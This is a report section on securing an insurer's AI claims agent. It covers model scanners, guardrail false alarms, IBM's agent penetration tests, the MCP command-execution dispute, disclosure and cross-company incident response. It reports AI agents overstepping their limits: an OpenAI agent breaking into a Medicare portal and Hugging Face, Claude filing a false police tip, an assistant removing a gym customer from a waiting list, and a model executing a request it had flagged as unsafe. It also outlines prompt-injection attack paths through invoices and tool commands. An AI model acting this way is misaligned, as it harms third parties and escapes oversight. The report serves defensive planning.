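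Even an imperfect list would help, because warnings often fail to reach the people who use a component. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models that a public database had flagged as unsafe and found 3,757 (22%) in the code of more than 5,000 open-source projects. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 program files that used these models and found no sign that developers verified where a model came from.

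A mention in code does not prove that anyone still runs the model. Some of the flags may also be wrong, because the database relies on scanning, and scanners of model files make many mistakes. These tools look for instructions that would run when a program opens the file. *DITTO* (2026), which presents another scanner, gives one reason they disagree: ModelScan mainly uses a list of forbidden operations, Fickling uses a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan combines the two.

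Two studies tested such scanners on files whose contents the researchers knew. For *Beyond F1* (2026), Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues built 135 labelled groups of artificial files at eBay. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) used an existing collection of 336 files and also tested the researchers' own scanner, ModelShield, which watches what a file does when it runs.

| Scanner | Study | Malicious items caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged | No verdict |
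|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Lan and colleagues | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 68 |
| ModelAudit | Lan and colleagues | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 |
| Fickling | Lan and colleagues | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 25 |
| ModelScan | *I Don't Care How You Hide It* | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 0 |
| PickleScan | *I Don't Care How You Hide It* | 79 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 0 |
| ModelShield | *I Don't Care How You Hide It* | 47 of 84 | 0 of 252 | 0 |

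ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict in the eBay test, so a summary of its accuracy would show 100%. But it reached no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious groups. If the contractor's software treated an unfinished scan as a pass, it would have admitted all 48. The contractor should reject any file without a clear verdict and have a person decide whether to try another scanner.

Running more scanners and rejecting whatever any of them flags did not help either. ModelAudit alone already caught everything, and adding the others left its 60 false alarms in place. Lan and colleagues point out that many of these alarms were for harmless files with features that could run code, and a cautious buyer might want such warnings. The contractor could avoid most arguments over these warnings by choosing models in one of the safer formats, which cannot carry such code.

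Scanners for agents' tools have a similar problem. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked 294 findings from a scanner of servers that connect agents to tools, and only 56% were correct. Precision was 79% to 93% for flaws that the scanner could recognise from a short piece of text, but only 17% to 24% for those that depended on how the program later used a value. A contractor without a security specialist can run this kind of scanner, but will struggle to tell which of its findings are correct.

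### What IBM's penetration tests found

Catalogues, test attacks and signatures help before an agent starts work, but once it is running, the insurer depends on runtime tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. The paper supports this with an analysis of eleven real attacks that such measures could have prevented.

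In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM tested two commercial agent products. One was a bug-fixing assistant, which they attacked in an isolated copy of its production environment, with access to its code. They found that an outsider who could only file a bug report could influence the assistant's proposed repairs and run commands on the machine that hosted it. From there, the testers could reach stored copies of other projects. The developers' filter for dangerous commands did not prevent this.

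On the platform for building agents, the testers could run their own programs on the provider's machines. Those programs had unrestricted access to the internet and could find data left over from earlier sessions. In one test the model classified a request as potentially unsafe but still carried it out, so the platform could not rely on the model to refuse unsafe requests.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend that every agent have a sandbox, detailed access rules, checks on its inputs and outputs, and logging. The access rules should depend on the user, the data and the current task, because a fixed role gives an agent the same powers regardless of what it has just read. At the insurer, a permission gateway could apply such a rule by allowing a payment only on the claim under discussion.

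An agent accesses files, networks and other programs at once, and each needs its own protection, so Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply ready-made security components. Companies have begun to offer such products. In October 2026, NVIDIA introduced two on its *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity* page: OpenShell, for securing and governing agents' work at scale, and Sentry, for securing agents as they run.

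The argument for ready-made components is persuasive where every customer needs the same thing, such as erasing data between sessions, but weaker for settings that depend on the business. For example, when Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code in February 2026, it came with sandboxes and detailed permission lists, but its rules applied at several levels, with complicated priorities among them. Users could weaken a protection by mistake, and an automated audit might not notice, because the rule was valid even though it was not what the user meant. The main session also ran outside the sandbox by default.

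That study did not test whether ready-made components reduce successful attacks, so the case for them still relies on two products and one review. The insurer should nevertheless prefer components that block all connections by default, because a connection left open by mistake could go unnoticed for a year. If the contractor instead forgets to open a connection to the payment system, the agent stops paying claims and someone notices within minutes.

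### Ten thousand alerts

Someone also needs to respond to alerts from guardrails that look for attacks. Suppose the contractor installs a guardrail that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal requests. It examines 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Number of requests | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Normal requests | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
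| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 | 989,906 |

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real, because normal requests outnumber attacks by almost ten thousand to one. If the million requests arrive in a month with 21 working days, there are about 480 alerts per working day. At two minutes each, reading them takes 16 hours, which is more than two people's working day.

The insurer has to staff this queue. The cloud company can display the alerts, and the contractor can adjust the filter, but neither knows which garages always write strange invoices. An analyst from the security team should read each alert first and pass doubtful claims to a clerk. The contractor should review the false alarms every week and correct the filter. The insurer should add this work to its table as a fourteenth activity and be accountable for it, since the contractor's duty to filter inputs does not include it.

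Combining the guardrail with a permission gateway is better than automatically blocking every flagged request, which would remove the queue but also turn away 9,999 legitimate requests. When the guardrail flags a request, the agent can still answer questions from public policy documents, but the gateway holds any payment or disclosure for a person to review. If one in 20 of the flagged legitimate requests would lead to such an action, and all the detected attacks would, the queue shrinks to about 595 alerts, of which 16% are real attacks, and takes less than an hour a day to review.

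### How realistic the guardrail's figures are

The assumed 1% false-alarm rate is within the range researchers have measured. On one set of harmless requests, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for the researchers' own system and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Over a million such requests, these rates would produce between about 1,000 and 22,000 false alarms.

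However, the insurer's agent also reads database records, emails and confirmations from other programs. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 prompt-injection detectors on this kind of text, using two simulated sets of agent tasks. False alarm rates on harmless text ranged from zero to more than 90%. One popular detector, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30% of the tool outputs in one set and 67% in the other. Since a single false alarm can stop a task, it would have stopped 69% of the tasks in the first set and 80% in the second.

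Detection rates were just as unstable. When set to allow 1% false alarms, the detector PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in a well-known benchmark, almost exactly the same figures as the guardrail in the example. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught only 2% of the attacks in one of the agent sets. Liu found that PIGuard's developers had trained it on inputs from the well-known benchmark, though not on the same attacks. The best detector overall, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% and 100% of the attacks in the two agent sets. Its developers had trained it on text that resembled agents' inputs.

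All these attacks came from public collections, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits. An attacker who studied a particular detector would evade it more often. The false-alarm rates do not depend on the attacker, and a detector with many false alarms in one agent set usually had many in the other.

Shire and Kim's *PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows another weakness that a good overall score can hide. On text similar to its training data, one of the seven detectors they tested scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. It still flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rate in normal use would be lower. But for the detectors they trained themselves, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while keeping false alarms on those prompts at 10% or below.

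Before choosing a guardrail, the contractor can replay a month of the agent's ordinary inputs through several candidates and count how many genuine claims each would have stopped. This requires permission to use the claims data for testing, but no attacks or security specialist. Measuring how many attacks each candidate catches takes more work, because someone has to plant test attacks in the same kinds of documents. The contractor should compare the candidates at the same low false-alarm rate and ask each supplier what data it used to train its guardrail.

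If the insurer cannot afford everything at once, it should start with the permission gateway, the sandbox and the logs, because they limit or record an attack even when no tool detects it. A guardrail is worth adding once the insurer has someone to read its alerts.

### Who pays for open tools, and who owns them

Most of these tools are free to download, but someone pays their maintainers. Microsoft and NVIDIA employ the main developers of PyRIT and garak. MITRE's recent work on ATLAS had contributions from 16 organisations, including JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group and other companies that buy more AI than they sell. Venture capital funded Promptfoo, another popular red-teaming tool. Sacra, an investment research company, describes Promptfoo's business model as "open core", with a free program that limits the number of test attacks and a paid version for companies.

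A tool can decline if its sponsor loses interest. To guard against this, MITRE (2026) announced an independent advisory council in February 2026 to support the integrity and long-term sustainability of its older catalogue, ATT&CK. The insurer could contribute test cases or staff time to a tool it depends on, which costs less than building its own and gives it some say in what the tool covers.

Ownership raises a different problem. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its tests into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents (OpenAI, 2026). Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used the tool, along with teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. Microsoft had taken a similar step with its own tool, PyRIT, in November 2025, when it announced new features for a PyRIT-based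 testing agent in its Foundry platform (Microsoft, 2025).

A customer could therefore buy the model, the platform and the tool that tests them from one company. That company would decide which attacks the tool includes and what counts as a successful attack. It could benefit without falsifying results, because changing the evaluator alone can alter garak's reported rates by up to a third. The company might also be slow to add an attack that exposes a weakness in its newest model when a launch is close.

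There are also good arguments for tools owned by model companies. A model company knows its product's weaknesses better than an outsider does and can afford to keep a tool current. Customers who would not install a separate tool may run one that is already in their platform. Promptfoo's founders have promised to keep it open source and to continue supporting other companies' models. Anyone can inspect the attacks and scoring rules in an open-source tool, and the licences of PyRIT and Promptfoo let others keep developing a copy if the owner neglects the original. Outside bodies can also test the tools, as the Cloud Security Alliance did with PyRIT in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026).

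But few customers will read the code, and a copy needs its own maintainers. The promise to support other models also has no stated end date or penalty. The insurer should use the built-in test for frequent checks and a tool from a different owner before it accepts a major release. Its testers should add some attacks based on real claims fraud and keep them from the suppliers, who could otherwise tune the agent to pass. The insurer should also keep its own copy of the raw responses. If a tool's owner later changes the scoring rules, the testers can apply the new rules to the old responses to see whether the agent has improved.

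## Reporting flaws and handling incidents across organisations

Suppose the insurer's testers discover that white text on an invoice can make the AI agent reveal another claimant's address. They can tighten the agent's permissions the same day, but they cannot retrain the model, and other companies' agents probably have the same weakness. Someone has to warn the model company without revealing the method to fraudsters. If a fraudster finds the flaw first, the insurer, its contractor and their suppliers have to stop the attack together, although none of them can see all of it.

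### Coordinated disclosure and flaws without a fix

The security industry usually handles such discoveries through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time, often 90 days. The delay gives the supplier time to fix the flaw, and the deadline discourages it from postponing the work. Serious flaws normally also get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue that helps users check whether they have an affected version.

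This procedure works poorly for flaws in AI systems, starting when the supplier tries to confirm the report. If an attack on a model succeeds 0.5% of the time, a supplier that repeats it 100 times has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it succeed. The insurer's testers should therefore report the model version, the number of attempts and successes, and the full text of each attempt.

A supplier may confirm the flaw but have no patch for it. Prompt injection, for example, will still work some of the time after 90 days. Publishing the attack helps fraudsters, while keeping it secret leaves other deployers with permissions that are too broad. A reasonable compromise is to publish what the attack can do and how to limit the damage, but withhold its exact wording for longer.

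One flaw can also affect many products. The finder then has to contact dozens of suppliers, some of which will patch sooner than others. Attackers can compare the first patched product with its previous version, work out what changed, and attack the products that are still unpatched.

A reported flaw is hardest to handle when the supplier considers the behaviour intended, because there may then be no patch, CVE number or warning to customers.

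### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. The insurer's contractor could use it to connect the agent to the claims database. A small program called an MCP server handles each connection. In the local version, known as STDIO, the application starts this server by running a command on its own computer.

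OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes this as a design flaw that can let attackers take over the computer. If an outsider can influence the command, the computer will run whatever the command contains. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* quotes OX's researchers, who found that the command runs even if no server starts. The user may see only an error message.

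The researchers raised the problem several times from November 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026), and published it in April 2026. They estimated that it affected up to 200,000 servers and software with more than 150 million downloads. The download figure overstates the number of computers at risk, because one computer can download the same software repeatedly. Their tests are stronger evidence. They ran commands on the live services of six companies with paying customers, as ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports. They also submitted a malicious test entry to eleven marketplaces for MCP servers, and nine accepted it, according to the cloud storage company Box.

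*Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". Claw Times, citing Infosecurity Magazine and The Register, says Anthropic considers developers responsible for checking what goes into the command. Anthropic also changed its security guidance to recommend using such connections with caution.

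There is a good argument for Anthropic's position. STDIO exists to start programs, so it can start harmful ones as well as useful ones, and the protocol has no way to distinguish the commands a developer intended from those they didn't. If an application lets strangers write the command, the fault is in the application, and its developer is best placed to see where the text came from. SecurityWeek notes that GitHub's installation was an exception in the researchers' tests, so a careful developer can prevent the attack. Changing the protocol might also break software that already uses it safely.

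OX Security argues that a design is at fault when so many developers use it unsafely. Its researchers made more than 30 disclosures, which led to patches for more than ten high-severity or critical flaws. But each patch protects one product, and the next developer to use the protocol can repeat the error. The company wants Anthropic to retire connections that pass on unchecked commands, run commands in a sandbox, and make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" if they need more freedom. It also proposes security checks for marketplace entries. OX Security sells security products and benefits from publicity, but the suppliers that issued patches evidently accepted that their own products were unsafe.

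Both sides have a point, because developers control who can influence a command and Anthropic controls what happens by default when a developer hasn't thought about that. OX Security has the better case on the default setting, because an explicit dangerous mode would protect inattentive developers and still let careful ones run whatever they need. A developer who switched that mode on and then let strangers write commands would still be at fault.

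The dispute also exposes a gap in the insurer's model contract, which requires the contractor to forward every security notice from its suppliers. A supplier that sees nothing wrong may edit a guidance page without issuing a notice, so the contractor should also follow researchers' reports and changes to its suppliers' guidance. It should allow the agent's application to start only servers on a fixed list, and only inside a sandbox. The insurer should keep the flaw on its list of open risks, with a named owner, because a patch may never arrive.

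### Early access and early leaks

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), an article on an Australian MP's website, reports that access was first limited to the American and British governments and around 50 American companies. By 4 June, Anthropic had extended it to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. These later participants had little time to benefit from early access, because five days later Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

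Giving the makers of widely used software early access also protects their customers. If the insurer's cloud company repairs a flaw in its platform, the insurer benefits without ever knowing about the flaw. But the arrangement favours organisations that the model company already knows, and it depends on keeping everyone else out. Anthropic had to investigate reports that unauthorised users had gained access to the model through a contractor's portal on the day it was announced.

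The PHP flaws of October 2026 show what can happen when news of a flaw leaks early. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had already leaked, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before sites were patched. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

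By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Quick patching and restricted access may have prevented worse damage, or attackers may have been slower than people feared. Limiting access was still sensible for an individual website, because a day of reduced service does much less harm than a stolen database.

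The insurer is unlikely to receive an early warning itself, so it should ask the contractor and the cloud company whether they do, and how quickly they can install an emergency patch outside working hours. It also needs a way to reduce its exposure before a patch exists. For example, it could stop the agent from opening attachments and have clerks read the invoices, while the agent continues to answer questions about policies.

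### Who exchanges warnings, and why companies hold back

Several groups exchange information about attacks on AI, but they serve different members.

| Group | Who takes part | What they exchange | What the insurer can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Technology and security companies, with OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance on its technical steering committee | Methods and guidance, which it publishes | Free documents, but no live warnings |
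| Frontier Model Forum | Large model companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Confidential information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Nothing directly; it depends on a member to pass on a warning |
| Sector information-sharing centres, such as FS-ISAC in finance | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Warnings of current attacks, details for recognising them, and guidance on AI | Live warnings, if it joins |

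CoSAI published six major pieces of work between September 2025 and May 2026, including guidance on MCP security that came out three months before OX Security's report. It lists publications and new members among its achievements but gives no figures on attacks prevented. The results of the two confidential exchanges are even harder for outsiders to judge.

The table also shows how a warning could fail to reach the insurer. One model company might tell another about a new injection technique through the Frontier Model Forum, and both could improve their models. But the insurer's contractor would not know to tighten the filters unless one of them also told its customers. Through a sector centre, insurers can warn one another about a fraudulent invoice, but none of them can change the model that acted on it.

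Sharing also suffers from free-riding, which means benefiting from other people's contributions without making any. Suppose 20 insurers belong to a sector centre. Writing a careful report on an attack costs one of them £2,000 in staff time and saves £500 for each of the other 19. The group gains £7,500 overall, but the insurer that writes the report loses £2,000. If each insurer considers only its own costs, nobody writes a report.

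The centre could make contributing reports a condition of membership, but members might then send worthless ones to meet the quota. Making reports quicker to write is more promising. A form could have fields for what the attacker planted, what the agent did, which model and tools it used, and what stopped it. A security analyst could complete this in half an hour, and other members could ask for more detail.

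Legal fears also discourage reporting. Policyholders' lawyers might use a report as evidence that the insurer had been careless. Logs contain personal data, and a supplier's contract may forbid customers to disclose test results. Competitors may worry that exchanging information breaks competition law. A standard form reduces most of these risks, because a lawyer can approve its questions once, and the form can exclude names, claims records and prices. Policyholders' lawyers might still use even a brief report against the insurer, since it shows when the insurer learned of the attack.

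### An AI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released. The agent had first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It read parts of internal files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

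| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's security team seeing it | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| From seeing the email to confirming the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
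| From the email to informing the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI was best placed to notice the breach, because it ran the agent and could record every action. It found the breach only later, in a review of billions of test and training runs. The Australian agencies also had a chance to notice, since one had resisted an attempt to access its data and the other's server had run an outsider's commands. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who considers the slow detection on both sides the main lesson. Sharma advises companies to assume that they would also miss such behaviour unless they monitor their agents in real time.

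The victim of an AI incident may notice it before the company whose models caused it. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, while trying to complete a test of their hacking ability, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

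OpenAI also chose a poor way to tell Services Australia. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The portal did have a flaw, but the email was also OpenAI's admission that its own agent had exploited it. A report of an intrusion needs a phone call to a named person, though a report of a flaw alone can wait for a daily check of the inbox.

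OpenAI had no agreed procedure to follow, but that hardly explains a delay of at least 29 days. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company, in a statement about another incident, said the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. A standard would help with borderline cases, but breaking into a government server is not a borderline case.

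The government was slow too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "unacceptable" and criticised OpenAI's delay, but his own office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Services Australia has also been late in reporting its own data breaches. An audit found that it had reported 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them (iTnews, *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*).

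In November 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that one recommendation was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and that the review also raised options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties".

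A reporting deadline would reduce free-riding, because every company would have to contribute. But the criminal offence could undermine the deadline, because a company that feared prosecution might search less thoroughly for breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own old records. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by treating prompt reporting as a mitigating factor and penalising companies that fail to search.

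The insurer should prepare both to receive warnings about such incidents and to give them. It needs a published security contact that someone checks seven days a week, and a telephone number for urgent reports. Its own agent could also harm people outside the company, for example by sending claimants' details to the wrong garage. The insurer would then have to give the kind of warning that OpenAI delayed.

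### A false police tip and a gym waiting list

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case in July, a model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

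Anthropic could have noticed its model's false tip to the police at once if it had required an alert whenever a model submitted a form to a real website. The police had less chance of noticing because their system marked the tip as spam. The spam label probably saved a detective some work, but it also made anyone less likely to ask who had sent the tip. Only Anthropic could establish that its model had invented the information, so it had to tell the police. The missing safeguard was a barrier between the model and live websites, and Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

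In the third case, in August, an ordinary user's AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) explains that the assistant achieved what its user asked for in a way the user had not explicitly approved, and that it could not reverse the removal.

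The user could have noticed the problem if the assistant had asked before changing someone else's booking. The gym's software could have refused the change, since a customer's account should never be able to alter another customer's place. The person who lost the place was the least likely to find out, because positions on a waiting list change for many ordinary reasons. The user should have told the gym, and the gym should have told the other customer and its software supplier. But someone booking a gym class does not expect to file an incident report and may not know whom to contact.

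The Australian Signals Directorate published its advice the day after the news report. For individuals, it repeated its earlier advice on low-risk tasks and human approval. It told organisations to test their websites for flaws and authenticate users properly. This advice is useful, but it leaves most of the work to the user and the gym. The assistant's developer could help every user at once by making the assistant ask before it affects a third party, and by adding a button for reporting unexpected actions to the developer.

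### Six steps when several companies are involved

An incident caused by one injected invoice could involve the insurer, the contractor, the cloud company and the model company. Most of the following procedure comes from CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) and is adapted here to the insurer.

1. **Detect.** A clerk, a policyholder or an automatic alert may be first to reveal the problem, so staff and customers need one number to call. CoSAI makes application developers and deployers responsible for detecting incidents, which here means the contractor and the insurer.
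2. **Stop.** The person on duty suspends the agent's payments and outgoing emails. An incident commander then takes charge of the response.
3. **Preserve.** The contractor copies the prompts, the model's exact replies, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls, and the version of the model and its instructions. Exact replies matter because the model may answer differently when investigators repeat the same question.
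4. **Notify.** The insurer tells its regulators and the people affected. The contractor tells the cloud company and the model company.
5. **Repair.** Each party fixes its own part, and the testers repeat the attack before anyone restores the agent's permissions.
6. **Review.** CoSAI recommends meeting within one to two weeks to look for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to blame. Each improvement needs an owner and a deadline.

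CoSAI and Microsoft differ on the order of the second and third steps. CoSAI wants investigators to make forensic copies before containment, because resetting an agent's memory can destroy evidence. Microsoft says to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. The insurer can satisfy both by first withdrawing the agent's permission to make payments or send email, which takes seconds and deletes nothing. The contractor can then copy the agent's memory and logs before resetting or restarting it.

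*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* also advises teams to secure the evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account, which helps people keep an open mind. Even a complete record may not settle which party was at fault, since Microsoft warns that an investigation may identify several contributing factors without isolating a single defect. Microsoft also notes that privacy settings can reduce the available evidence. The insurer should decide before an incident which prompts it may lawfully keep, because it cannot later recover records that were never made.

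Good records can also limit a shutdown. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that an organisation that cannot tell the extent of an incident may suspend far more than necessary. If the logs show that only the invoice reader processed the hidden text, the insurer can keep its policy chatbot running.

In CoSAI's example of internal roles, the incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident, taking a model offline and producing the final report. Engineers are accountable for the technical investigation, and the legal team for external communications. The example covers only one organisation, so the insurer should add a named contact at the contractor, with a deputy, and ask the contractor for its contacts at the other two companies.

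### When to intervene

A response also needs thresholds, but RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that the industry's safety frameworks had no clear ones for triggering an emergency response. The table gives the triggers and target times for CoSAI's five example tiers of intervention, and its last column applies them to the insurer.

| Tier | CoSAI's trigger | Action and target time | Who decides | Example at the insurer |
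|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Minor threshold breach | Soft guidance, with no fixed time | Automated system | The agent looks up unusually many claims, and the system instructs it to confirm each claim number |
| T2 | Approaching a boundary | Redirection in under 5 minutes | AI operations staff | The agent has issued 35 of the day's 40 refunds, and staff send new requests to clerks |
| T3 | Policy breach | Pause and review in under 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff | The agent tries to open a claim unrelated to the caller |
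| T4 | Safety violation | Halt in under 10 seconds | Incident commander | The agent emails one claimant's records to another |
| T5 | Existential risk | Immediate emergency shutdown | CISO or another executive | An attacker controls the agent's platform and can reach the insurer's other systems |

CoSAI does not define "existential risk" here, so the table uses it to mean a danger to the whole company. The insurer should also keep its rule that any clerk on duty may stop the agent. The fourth column then shows who must act if nobody has yet.

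The shortest response targets are realistic only if software carries out the action. If the agent answers ten emails a minute, it can send 50 in the five minutes allowed for a tier 2 response. The email system should therefore block any message that contains another claimant's records and inform the incident commander afterwards. CoSAI expects an organisation whose agent acts without supervision to test its escalation procedures across all five tiers.

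### A one-hour rehearsal

CoSAI recommends holding discussion exercises every quarter. An hour's practice at that interval would put the insurer ahead of most organisations, since few respondents in ISACA's poll reported a regularly tested way to halt AI.

The rehearsal uses a practice copy of the agent and invented policyholders. The facilitator sends an invoice with hidden text and scripts the agent's response because the real model might resist the attack. The insurer can shorten the target times below as people improve.

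| Target time | What should have happened | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The invoice arrives, and the agent emails out invented records and prepares false refunds | Facilitator |
| 5 minutes | Someone has noticed and suspended payments and outgoing email | Clerk or security analyst on duty |
| 10 minutes | An incident commander has taken charge and started a written timeline | Security team |
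| 15 minutes | The logs, the agent's memory, its instructions and the model version are in safe storage | Contractor |
| 20 minutes | The contractor has reached its contacts at the cloud company and the model company | Contractor |
| 30 minutes | A list shows whose records left the company and which refunds are false | Database team and claims clerks |
| 40 minutes | Draft notices to the regulator and policyholders are ready | Legal team |
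| 50 minutes | A temporary fix has stopped the same invoice, and clerks are processing urgent claims by hand | Contractor and head of claims |
| 60 minutes | Every missed target has an owner and a repair date | Incident commander |

The model company may not want to join a small customer's rehearsal, but the contractor can still check that the company's emergency contact works and ask how long a reply normally takes. If the only contact is a general inbox, the insurer will know before a real attack that a reply may be slow.

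Later rehearsals should be harder. The facilitator could hold one on a Saturday, make the contractor's first contact unavailable, or begin with a phone call from a garage that has received a stranger's medical report. The call tests whether the person who answers recognises an incident when an outsider reports it. The facilitator should also send a test message to the insurer's public security inbox a few days before one of the rehearsals, without telling the team, and record how long it takes someone to read it.
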